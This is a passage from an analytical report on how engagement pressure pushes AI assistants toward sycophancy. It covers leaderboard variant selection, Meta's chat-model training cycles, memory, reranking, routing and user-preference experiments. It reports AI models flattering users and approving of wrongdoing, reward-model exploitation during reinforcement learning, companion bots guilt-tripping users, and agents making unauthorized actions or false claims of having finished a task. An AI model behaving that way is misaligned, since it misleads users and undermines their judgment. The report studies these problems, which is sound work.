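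This dispute matters a great deal for the fairness of the rankings but less for engagement pressure, and the operators' defense strengthens the concern about that pressure. If luck contributes little, the winning variant is the one voters prefer, and choosing it moves the released model toward voters' tastes. The 38-point gap between the two different variants, if it is real, means that voters would pick the better-liked one about 55% of the time. Publishing every private score, as Singh and colleagues recommended, would make the rankings more transparent but wouldn't stop a company from releasing the variant voters liked most.

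Arena can also influence training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. A narrow ban would forbid training on the votes if it counted Arena's visitors as users, but neither ban would forbid training on the visitors' prompts alone.

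Meta's use of the leaderboard caused a public dispute in April 2025. Its Llama 4 Maverick entry rose to second place, but people who tried the released model didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, said the entry was a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head results and added the public version to the site. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the rankings for style and tone, the customized model dropped.

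In this case, the public votes influenced Meta's advertising more than its product, because the model that impressed voters wasn't the one people could download.

### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in place by April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before a model's public launch to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. Developers also can't halt the test of a public model once it has begun.

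These rules address the Llama 4 problem, but they also strengthen the link between votes and products. A company that enters a charming version to get a high score now has to release that version instead of a more sober one.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw variants before testing is finished. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit, such as three variants at a time. If voters' approval of the variants follows a bell curve, the best of 27 is about 2.0 standard deviations above average and the best of three only 0.85, so the limit would cut the effect of selection by more than half. But a large company could avoid the limit by running the first rounds of testing on its own users.

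Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for AI agents based partly on user behavior, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to track failures including unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of having finished a task. Developers could use such a score to reject a variant that people like but that misleads them. The failures Arena named when it introduced the index didn't include flattery, so a sycophantic chat model could still do well on both the index and the vote.

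## Meta's social chat models and what a ban would have removed from them

The fullest public account of building a chatbot for engagement comes from Meta and covers the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. From January 2024 to April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, using a repeating process it calls CharacterFlywheel. Its researchers explain which data trained the model and which decisions depended on user tests, so readers can see which parts of the process each ban would have removed.

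### One development cycle

Each cycle began with conversations, which at first came from inside Meta. After the public launch in July 2024, the researchers also sampled users' conversations and filtered them for safety and privacy. Annotators compared answers to the same message and chose the more engaging one. They also marked answers that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote some of them.

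The researchers then trained reward models to predict the annotators' choices. By the end of 2024, the latest one agreed with annotators about 75% of the time when they judged answers in fixed conversations and about 65% when they chatted with the model themselves. A reward model did little better than chance on chats collected after its training, so Meta needed new annotations in every cycle.

To update the chat model, the researchers had existing models write several answers to each of many messages. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers added the best one to the fine-tuning data if its score was high enough. This is best-of-n sampling, but with the winning answers used as training examples. Meta fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers and other data, used a small set of preference pairs to fix urgent problems, and then applied reinforcement learning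 to raise the scores the reward model gave the chat model's answers.

A candidate that passed automated tests and human comparisons went into a seven-day A/B test. Typically, 10% of traffic went to the new version and another 10% to the current one. The researchers tested promising changes to the training recipe in the same way.

### What the user tests measured

Meta judged each version by two numbers. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and engagement depth measures how much they do when they use it:

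breadth = average, over everyone in the group, of the share of periods in which the person used the product

depth = total activity in the group / number of people with any activity

The researchers give daily participation and total messages sent as examples of inputs to these formulas. They report both results as relative changes, so a rise in breadth from 50% to 51% counts as a 2% gain.

Depth alone can be misleading because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20 each, for an average of 11. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 14, although the group sends fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

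The table below shows results for the eight versions released after launch. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models preferred the new version's answers to the old version's. One reward model was trained on annotated user conversations and the other on annotated internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
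| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements, but only four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both breadth and depth by more than the margin of error. If each test compared a version with its predecessor and the gains lasted, the combined gains would be about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. But seven days is too short to tell whether people keep using a new version more once they are used to it, and the researchers note that model updates don't explain all of the growth in use.

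Version 12 was the failure, with engagement falling slightly. The reward model for user conversations strongly preferred it, while the one for internal conversations preferred its predecessor. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had exploited errors in the reward model, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They decided to keep future win rates below 65% and reported that later versions had stayed within the limit, but their own figures put version 14 at 68.1%, and it still had the largest gain in breadth. The disagreement between the two reward models was probably a better warning than the high win rate.

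### How the models changed

The share of the models' answers with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, while the share with a preachy tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. The models also got better at staying in character. They violated a character's instructions in 26.6% of answers in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8.

After the launch, the average answer shrank from 68 tokens in version 8 to 45 in version 15, but on Chatbot Arena, longer answers tended to win votes. Users evidently reward different things depending on the product and how the company measures their approval.

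The figures for emojis conflict. The researchers describe a large overall increase, with spikes in versions 11 and 12, but in their full table of results, the share of answers with emojis falls from 28% in version 1 to 17% in version 12.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. Those messages include answers from previous versions of the model, so a habit that users once liked can persist through the prompts even after it is no longer rewarded directly.

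Scores on standard benchmarks mostly fell at first. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. By version 14, the MATH score had risen to 58.7%, and the score on a broad knowledge test was slightly above the original model's. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6% in version 7 and 55.8% in version 14. Engagement rose throughout most of this period, so it had no consistent relationship with benchmark scores.

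### User tests as a guide to training

Meta also used A/B tests to choose training methods. In one test, it compared two reinforcement-learning methods, using the same starting model and data for both. Online DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO uses the scores of all the answers in a group. The GRPO version had 1.5% more breadth, and Meta adopted it.

Another test compared sources of prompts. One model trained on recent conversations with the latest version, and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The recent conversations produced 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth. They let the model practice on the situations it would soon face. Annotators' preferences supplied the reward, so users did not have to rate any answers.

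Meta also credits two image features with gains in breadth. Version 9 let users ask a character for an image, and version 10 let the model decide to make one by itself. Meta attributes gains of 1.7% and 2.1% to these features, but those figures match the total gains of the two versions, and Meta acknowledges that version 10 had other improvements, so the features' separate effects are uncertain.

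User behavior also influenced what annotators looked for. After version 12 had disappointing results in its user test and the researchers noticed that it used emojis heavily, they changed the annotation guidelines and training data mix for the next three versions. The engagement results therefore indirectly influenced later models' weights.

### Applying the two bans

User ratings and behavior entered the training data more directly through the predictions of two models. One estimated whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, the researchers found these predictions unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model scored wordy answers higher than useful questions. Users also tended to give a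 thumbs-up at the end of a chat, which led the model to score pleasantries such as "have a good night" higher. Thumbs-ups were more common in some kinds of conversation than others, so the model could predict them from the type of conversation without judging the answer.

For these reasons, and because version 12 had failed, Meta used the two predictions only as extra scores for choosing which sampled answers to fine-tune on. The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The bans would have affected the process as follows.

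| Part of the process | Narrow ban | Wide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing fine-tuning answers by predicted thumbs-ups | Open to dispute | Removed |
| Choosing fine-tuning answers by predicted continuation | Stays | Removed |
| Reward models trained on annotators' judgments of engagement | Stays | Stays |
| Users' conversations as prompts for training | Stays | Stays |
| Seven-day tests of versions and training methods | Stays | Stays |
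| Changes to annotation guidelines after a user test | Stays | Stays |
| Image generation and other features | Stays | Stays |

The narrow ban might have removed nothing, because thumbs-ups reached the chat model only through a separate prediction model, as hearts did in the experiment by Han and colleagues. The wide ban would have removed both predictions, so Meta would have had to rank sampled answers using other scores, such as those from its annotator-based reward models.

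Removing the two predictions from training would probably have changed little, because both correlated strongly with the annotators' reward model and were higher for the same versions. But two scores can rank versions the same way overall and still differ on many individual answers. Meta's published tests also don't compare a model trained with the two predictions against an otherwise identical one trained without them.

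The pre-launch versions offer a rough substitute for that comparison. Meta built the first seven without regular user traffic to learn from, apart from a few small tests. The share of positive answers still rose from 47% to 56%. Human raters preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37% of comparisons and version 7 in 46%. Small A/B tests of versions 2, 3 and 4 also pointed to modest gains in engagement, although some were within the margin of error. Paid annotators asked to judge engagement therefore seem able to move a model in this direction largely by themselves, though other parts of the training data changed over the same months.

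Neither ban would have affected who could use the characters. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The company planned a separate version for teenagers, limited to topics such as education, sport and hobbies.

### Predicting return visits without training on them

Meta has since found another use for predictions of user behavior, one that even the wide ban would allow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for an unnamed assistant. User tests take seven days and can each compare only a handful of candidate models, so the researchers trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Each candidate answers the same 4,832 test prompts, and the classifier scores the answers.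 A formula then uses the average score and three other features to predict how engagement will change. One of these features is whether the candidate belongs to a more or less capable class of model than the current one.

The researchers fixed the formula and then checked it against eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons. Tests with real users showed a clear difference in 68 of these. The system predicted a difference in 75 and was right in 58. The user test was inconclusive in the other 17, and the system never predicted a change in the wrong direction.

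Much of this success came from comparing models of different capability, where the classifier's raw score was usually wrong about the direction of the difference and the capability label corrected it. In the 78 comparisons between similarly capable models, the system predicted 42 differences and was right about 25 of them. This result is more relevant because Meta mainly uses the system to choose among system prompts and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), and most of those choices are between similar models.

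The wide ban would forbid training an assistant on the classifier's scores but would allow developers to use them to pick a checkpoint. Li and colleagues use the scores only to decide which candidates to test with users, and base release decisions on those tests and on human review. They also warn that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, since someone may return within six hours because the first answer didn't help.

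### Did the social chat models become more sycophantic?

Meta reports no measure of sycophancy for its social chat models. The researchers mention it only when explaining why thumbs-ups favor pleasantries. Their measures of tone come closest, but these can't show whether a model that sounds less preachy has stopped lecturing people unnecessarily or stopped telling them when they are wrong.

Higher engagement isn't good evidence of sycophancy either, because many other things keep people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation among people who were often very heavy users, so romance may be a sign of an absorbing conversation rather than its cause.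 Companion apps also try to make users feel guilty about leaving, which doesn't require agreeing with them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) gives "I exist solely for you" as an example.

Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it and then kept to practical tasks, including some who stopped using AI for emotional matters. If enough of Meta's users reacted this way, its A/B tests would have favored less sycophantic versions.

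Meta could check this by testing all 15 versions for sycophancy, if it still has them. If sycophancy had already risen across the first seven, users' thumbs-ups could hardly be the main cause, and a more likely cause would be what annotators found engaging.

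## System prompts, personality settings, memory and routing

After release, a company can keep adjusting an assistant to its users' tastes without changing the language model's weights. Some of these adjustments apply to all users, and others vary by user.

| Method | What changes | What can guide it | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before every conversation | Complaints, user tests, predicted approval | Within hours |
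| Personality setting | Instructions for one user | The user's own choice | In the next conversation or sooner |
| Memory | Notes about one user | Past conversations | In the next conversation or sooner |
| Reranking | Which of several answers the user sees | Predictions of user behavior | At every message |
| Routing | Which model answers | Ratings, behavior, correctness | At every message |

### Changing the system prompt

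In April 2025, OpenAI toned down the sycophantic GPT-4o update overnight by editing the system prompt, whereas restoring the older model took about a day.

A system prompt may also have contributed to the original problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects." OpenAI didn't mention the prompt when it explained the likely causes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the weights and how much from the prompt, which a ban on training with ratings would not have changed.

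OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues that prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card doesn't give these figures for the April prompt change, so it doesn't show how much weaker a prompt is than further training.

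Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* describes users' complaints that GPT-5 felt "sterile", after which OpenAI promised to make it warmer. A company can make a model warmer by retraining it or by rewriting its system prompt, and neither ban restricts the prompt.

### Searching for a prompt that users like

A company can use automated prompt optimization, in which a language model proposes variations on the current prompt. A program runs the same test messages through the assistant with each variation, scores the answers and keeps the prompts that scored best. The language model then proposes variations on those, and the process repeats until the scores stop rising.

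The loop finds prompts that help with math if the score counts correct answers to math problems, but if the score measures user approval, it keeps any wording that pleases people, whatever the reason. Suppose one prompt tells the assistant to acknowledge what is right in the user's view before raising problems, and a variation adds that it should raise only serious ones. If users prefer the variation, the next round starts from it. After several rounds, the assistant may rarely criticize anyone, even though each instruction looked reasonable and nobody asked for flattery.

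Prompts also cost much less to produce than models, so a company can test many more of them. The best of 1,000 candidates has a user score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.4 for the best of eight. If the correlation between user score and sycophancy is 0.5, as in the earlier example, choosing the best of 1,000 prompts raises sycophancy by 1.6 standard deviations instead of 0.7. But prompts may differ less in behavior than separately trained models, which would make each standard deviation smaller. A company would also need a reward model to score so many candidates, and some winners would score well only because of its errors.

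Meta already does part of this when it uses predicted return visits to choose which system prompts to test on users.

Live users can also provide the score, as long as the program doesn't waste their time on poor candidates. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, describe a method for matching a person with one model from a large pool. The user sees two models' answers to the same question and picks one. The program updates its estimates of what the user cares about and how much they would like each model, including models they haven't tried. In simplified form, it then gives each model the score

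estimated appeal + β × uncertainty,

where a larger β makes the program more willing to try models it knows little about. With β at 1, a model with an estimated appeal of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.70. It goes into the next comparison ahead of a model with an appeal of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which scores 0.65. The user can add comments such as "I need a cheap model", and the search respects limits on money and number of rounds.

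Nguyen and colleagues designed this method for practical choices, such as which assistant a small clinic should use for both medicine and billing. It could also choose among prompts, and it never changes a model's weights.

### Different settings for different users

Choosing one of eight models for everybody carries too little information to tailor flattery to particular people. But a program that chooses one of eight prompts separately for each user can use up to 3 bits of information per user.

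Two prompts would be enough to target flattery. Suppose a company has a blunt prompt and a flattering one, and a program shows each user answers from both. A user who picks the flattering answer 70% of the time has a 95% chance of picking it in most of 15 comparisons. A user who picks it only 30% of the time is equally likely to pick the blunt answer in most of them. The program can then give each person the prompt whose answers they chose more often. This hypothetical product would flatter mainly the people who reward flattery, much like the trained models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Both bans would allow it, because it uses the ratings only to choose between prompts.

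Letting people choose for themselves is easier to defend. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised users more ways to shape ChatGPT's behavior, including a choice of default personalities, according to Georgetown Law. Someone who selects an encouraging personality during a hard month knows what they asked for and can change it back, while someone else can ask for blunt criticism of a business plan. No single default suits hundreds of millions of people, so banning all adjustment to users' tastes would take away control that many of them want.

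This argument is weaker when people don't know a setting exists. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* says that ChatGPT's additional model controls are in a menu that most users never open. If the same is true of personality settings, the default matters more than the range of choices.

Companies can also use people's behavior to decide which options to show first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that ChatGPT's rankings of plugins (add-on tools) would favor those that people keep using after installation. This changes the product without training the language model. Ranking spreadsheet tools this way is probably harmless, but a company could use the same method to rank personalities.

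### What a user profile does to an answer

Memory features often place a short profile of the user before the conversation. The third study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such profiles make models agree when they shouldn't. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented people. Each message contained a claim and was designed to invite unwarranted agreement. They gave the messages to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, first with no personal information and then in 12 other conditions.

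In some conditions, the model first saw a one-paragraph profile, either of the person the researchers had written the message for or of somebody else. In others, it saw about 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, which was either an invented person's chat history, a series of unrelated math, science and coding questions, or a mixture of the two. The model wrote only the final answer, so every model responded to the same text. An AI grader then judged whether the answer had accepted a claim it should have corrected or doubted. On 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

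| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile only | +6.97 points |
| Matching profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 points |
| Matching profile, then math, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Math, science and coding only | −1.45 points |

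The matching profile alone led to about one extra case of inappropriate agreement in every 14 messages. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. On average, the effect was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages.

Somebody else's profile had little effect on agreement, which suggests that the personal details mattered, not just the presence of a profile. But somebody else's conversation still raised agreement, so social or personal talk may have an effect of its own. The profile mattered less when a long conversation followed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the profile may lose influence as it gets further from the question, or that a personal conversation provides much of the same information.

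The wording of the message also affected the models' responses. When they had no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writer seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writer seemed open to it. An assistant can therefore adapt to what someone wants to hear without any memory of them.

The messages were deliberately difficult and the people were invented, so the result doesn't show how often memory causes problems in ordinary use. After the April rollback, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

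### Evidence from real conversation histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories instead. For two weeks, 38 American students used a study chatbot for questions they would normally ask an AI model, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts taken from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each case, so the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

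They compared answers without any context to answers that followed either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile made from it.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
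| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. Only the profile was accompanied by an instruction to personalize the answer, so Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. None of their conditions gave models a profile without the instruction, so they couldn't separate the two effects. If they are right, a company could reduce the problem by rewriting one sentence of the system prompt while keeping the memory feature.

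These effects are much larger than the 7 points in Meta's study, but the tests differ in many ways. Jain and colleagues used only 10 conflicts and limited each answer to 75 words, which left little room for both sympathy and criticism. Their AI judge also agreed with the human majority less often, 81.5% of the time. The results also differ for impersonal text. A long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement in Meta's study, whereas unrelated conversations in Jain's study raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is less reliable because the model wrote nonsense after more than half of the unrelated conversations, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

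Jain and colleagues also had the students rate two models' explanations of political topics. Access to a student's history brought a model's explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale.

In both studies, the profile changed the answers even though nobody had rated anything, so memory can make an assistant more sycophantic without any engagement pressure. That pressure can return through memory if the system records which kinds of answers a person liked, or if a company decides what to store by testing which version of memory brings people back.

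Sycophancy barely changed in GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus when they were given a user profile, so an assistant can have memory without becoming much more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which remembered details influenced an answer and letting them control how much the assistant personalizes.

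OpenAI has introduced some controls of this kind. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's default model is now more direct, more clear, and less wrong* (2026) describes a feature that shows where remembered context came from. In August 2026, OpenAI also let users turn on memory and custom instructions in temporary chats, which otherwise ignore both. A user who suspects flattery can ask the same question with and without personalization and compare the answers.

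### Showing the answer that users will probably like

A company can also use best-of-n sampling in the live product, with a reward model that predicts user behavior. Chai Research ran an early large-scale test in its app, which lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, fine-tuned on novels. The model wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw only the one that a reward model scored highest.

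The reward models were small versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the app's conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the answer without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. For 30 days, the researchers compared new users of each version that used reranking with new users of the same chatbot without it.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
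|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and those in the last column have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Reranking clearly brought more people back, even though the chatbot's weights were the same for everyone. The group with the longest conversations didn't have the highest return rate. Perhaps some answers kept people talking that day without making them want to return, while avoiding bad answers mattered more over a month.

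Explicit ratings were much less useful. Of the messages users rated, 84% got the maximum four stars, so the ratings did little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. A reward model trained to predict four-star answers lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. In another test, a model trained to predict whether people would keep talking lengthened them by 51%. The difference may be partly due to the amount of rating data, since the app asked for ratings on only 5% of answers. Still, a rule that covered only explicit ratings would have let Chai keep using its most useful signals.

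Using ten times as many training examples increased the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, compared with only 5 for a reward model ten times larger. This favors companies that already have many users, since they have more data. Choosing from 16 answers instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14% but took four times as much computing. One extra second of delay also shortened conversations by 3%. The company therefore kept four answers as its default.

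Irvine and colleagues showed that reranking can increase engagement, but they didn't measure sycophancy. A reply can keep someone talking because it is funny or continues a story, so the increase in engagement doesn't show that reranking increases flattery.

### Choosing which model answers

A router decides which of several models answers a message, usually to save money or time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred an answer, and whether answers were correct. The router therefore learned from both ratings and behavior, and could apply what it learned to every message.

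A router only chooses which model answers, so its effect on sycophancy depends on how much the models differ. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test and its reasoning model scored 0.040, so moving messages between them could change the average very little. Routing would matter more if one of the models resembled GPT-4o, which scored 0.145. Sending a fifth of the main model's messages to such a model would raise the average score to about 0.071, an increase of more than a third.

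OpenAI later rolled back its router, apparently partly because of engagement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Shortly after launch, use of those models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers. Reasoning models also cost more to run, which gave OpenAI another reason to roll the router back. If the source is right, engagement pressure favored quick answers over more careful ones, which could harm users even if neither model flatters them.

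Routing can also work against what users want. In September 2025, responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said OpenAI was testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional messages to a more careful model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to single messages and could override the default model, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. OpenAI was using routing for safety, but this gave some users less control over which model answered them.

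Other routers learn directly from people's preferences. *RouteLLM* (2024) trained several on Chatbot Arena votes to decide when a question needed a strong, expensive model. They worked well on open-ended conversation, but on a broad test of knowledge they did about as badly as random choice until the researchers added other training data. Few of the votes were on questions like those in the test. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes GMTRouter, which links users, models, questions and answers in a network to choose a model that suits each person's history.

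### Do routers and rerankers count as language models?

The narrow and wide bans both restrict how companies train "a language model". If this means only the model that writes the answers, a company may train a router or reranker on any user data under either ban.

If the bans cover every language model in the product, whether they apply to a given part depends on how engineers build it. Chai's rerankers were language models with an added scoring layer. The narrow ban would forbid training them on star ratings but allow training on continued conversations, while the wide ban would forbid both. *AdaptRouter* (2026) also uses language models as routers, each with 0.8 billion parameters. They learned from measured quality and cost, which both bans allow, but a company could train similar routers on ratings.

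Under this broader reading, the bans would restrict routers that use a language model but not routers that do the same job without one. *RouteLLM* trained both kinds on votes. One of its routers used a language model, and another used matrix factorization, which represents questions and models as lists of numbers. A company could therefore comply by switching to matrix factorization. The broader reading would also stop companies from building most reward models, including those they use only to compare candidates before release.

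It is also hard to keep choosing answers separate from training on them over time. Irvine and colleagues planned to fine-tune both the chatbot and its reward model on the latest conversations, which would include answers that an earlier reward model had chosen. Fine-tuning on those answers would teach the chatbot some of what the reward model had learned about users. If the wide ban covers training on such answers, a company would have to keep every reranked conversation out of its training data.

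## Users' choice among competing assistants

Even if a company obeyed the wide ban, ran no user tests and never adjusted its prompts to please anyone, its users could still leave for an assistant they liked better. The assistants people prefer gain users and revenue, the revenue pays for the next models, and other companies copy what seems to have worked. If people prefer flattery, it can spread this way even if no developer measures engagement.

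### How market selection works

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the more successful types in a population spread, and it works for products too. Let xᵢ be assistant i's share of all users, and let fᵢ be the rate at which its user base grows or shrinks. Then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − average growth rate),

where the average weights each assistant by its share. An assistant gains share whenever its user base grows faster than average, or shrinks more slowly.

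Suppose two assistants start with a million users each and nobody new joins. The more flattering one keeps 92% of its users each month, and the other keeps 90%. The ratio between their user bases grows by a factor of 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022, every month. After two years the ratio is 1.69, so the flattering assistant has about 63% of the remaining users. After five years it has about 79%.

But only about 135,000 and 80,000 users remain after those 24 months, so shares in a real market also depend on where the others went and who replaced them. If newcomers pick assistants in proportion to their current popularity, perhaps because friends recommend them, the flattering assistant's share keeps rising. If everyone who leaves one assistant moves to the other, the flattering assistant's share levels off at about 56%, because more users leave it as it grows.

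When users move to a more flattering assistant, the average user's exposure to flattery may rise only slightly at first. Suppose two assistants have equal shares of users, and the first flatters people in 30% of its answers and the second in 20%. If the first assistant's share grows to 63%, average exposure rises from 25% to about 26%. If the second company copies the first, exposure rises to 30%. Imitation can therefore increase exposure more than users switching assistants does. It can also start sooner, because managers only have to believe that flattery explains a rival's success. Public leaderboards make copying easier by showing every company what voters like.

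### What people preferred in experiments

The best-known evidence that people prefer flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Using an AI judge to classify the answers, they calculated what share of those that took a clear position explicitly approved.

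On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models approved far more often. On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" where the forum had judged the poster wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were sent, the models approved 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Their chart labels suggest that this difference is in percentage points. If so, the models affirmed users in about 87% of the general requests for advice.

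They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, and read an answer that either approved of their behavior or told them they had been wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic model in this experiment approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

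After the live chats, people who had talked with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and, in the live chats, said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

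Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who wants honest advice may therefore choose a flattering assistant over its competitors by mistake. Telling participants whether a human or an AI had written the answer didn't change how much it swayed them.

The experiments had no neutral version, so people may have disliked being told they were wrong more than they liked being flattered. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral answers as approval.

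In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

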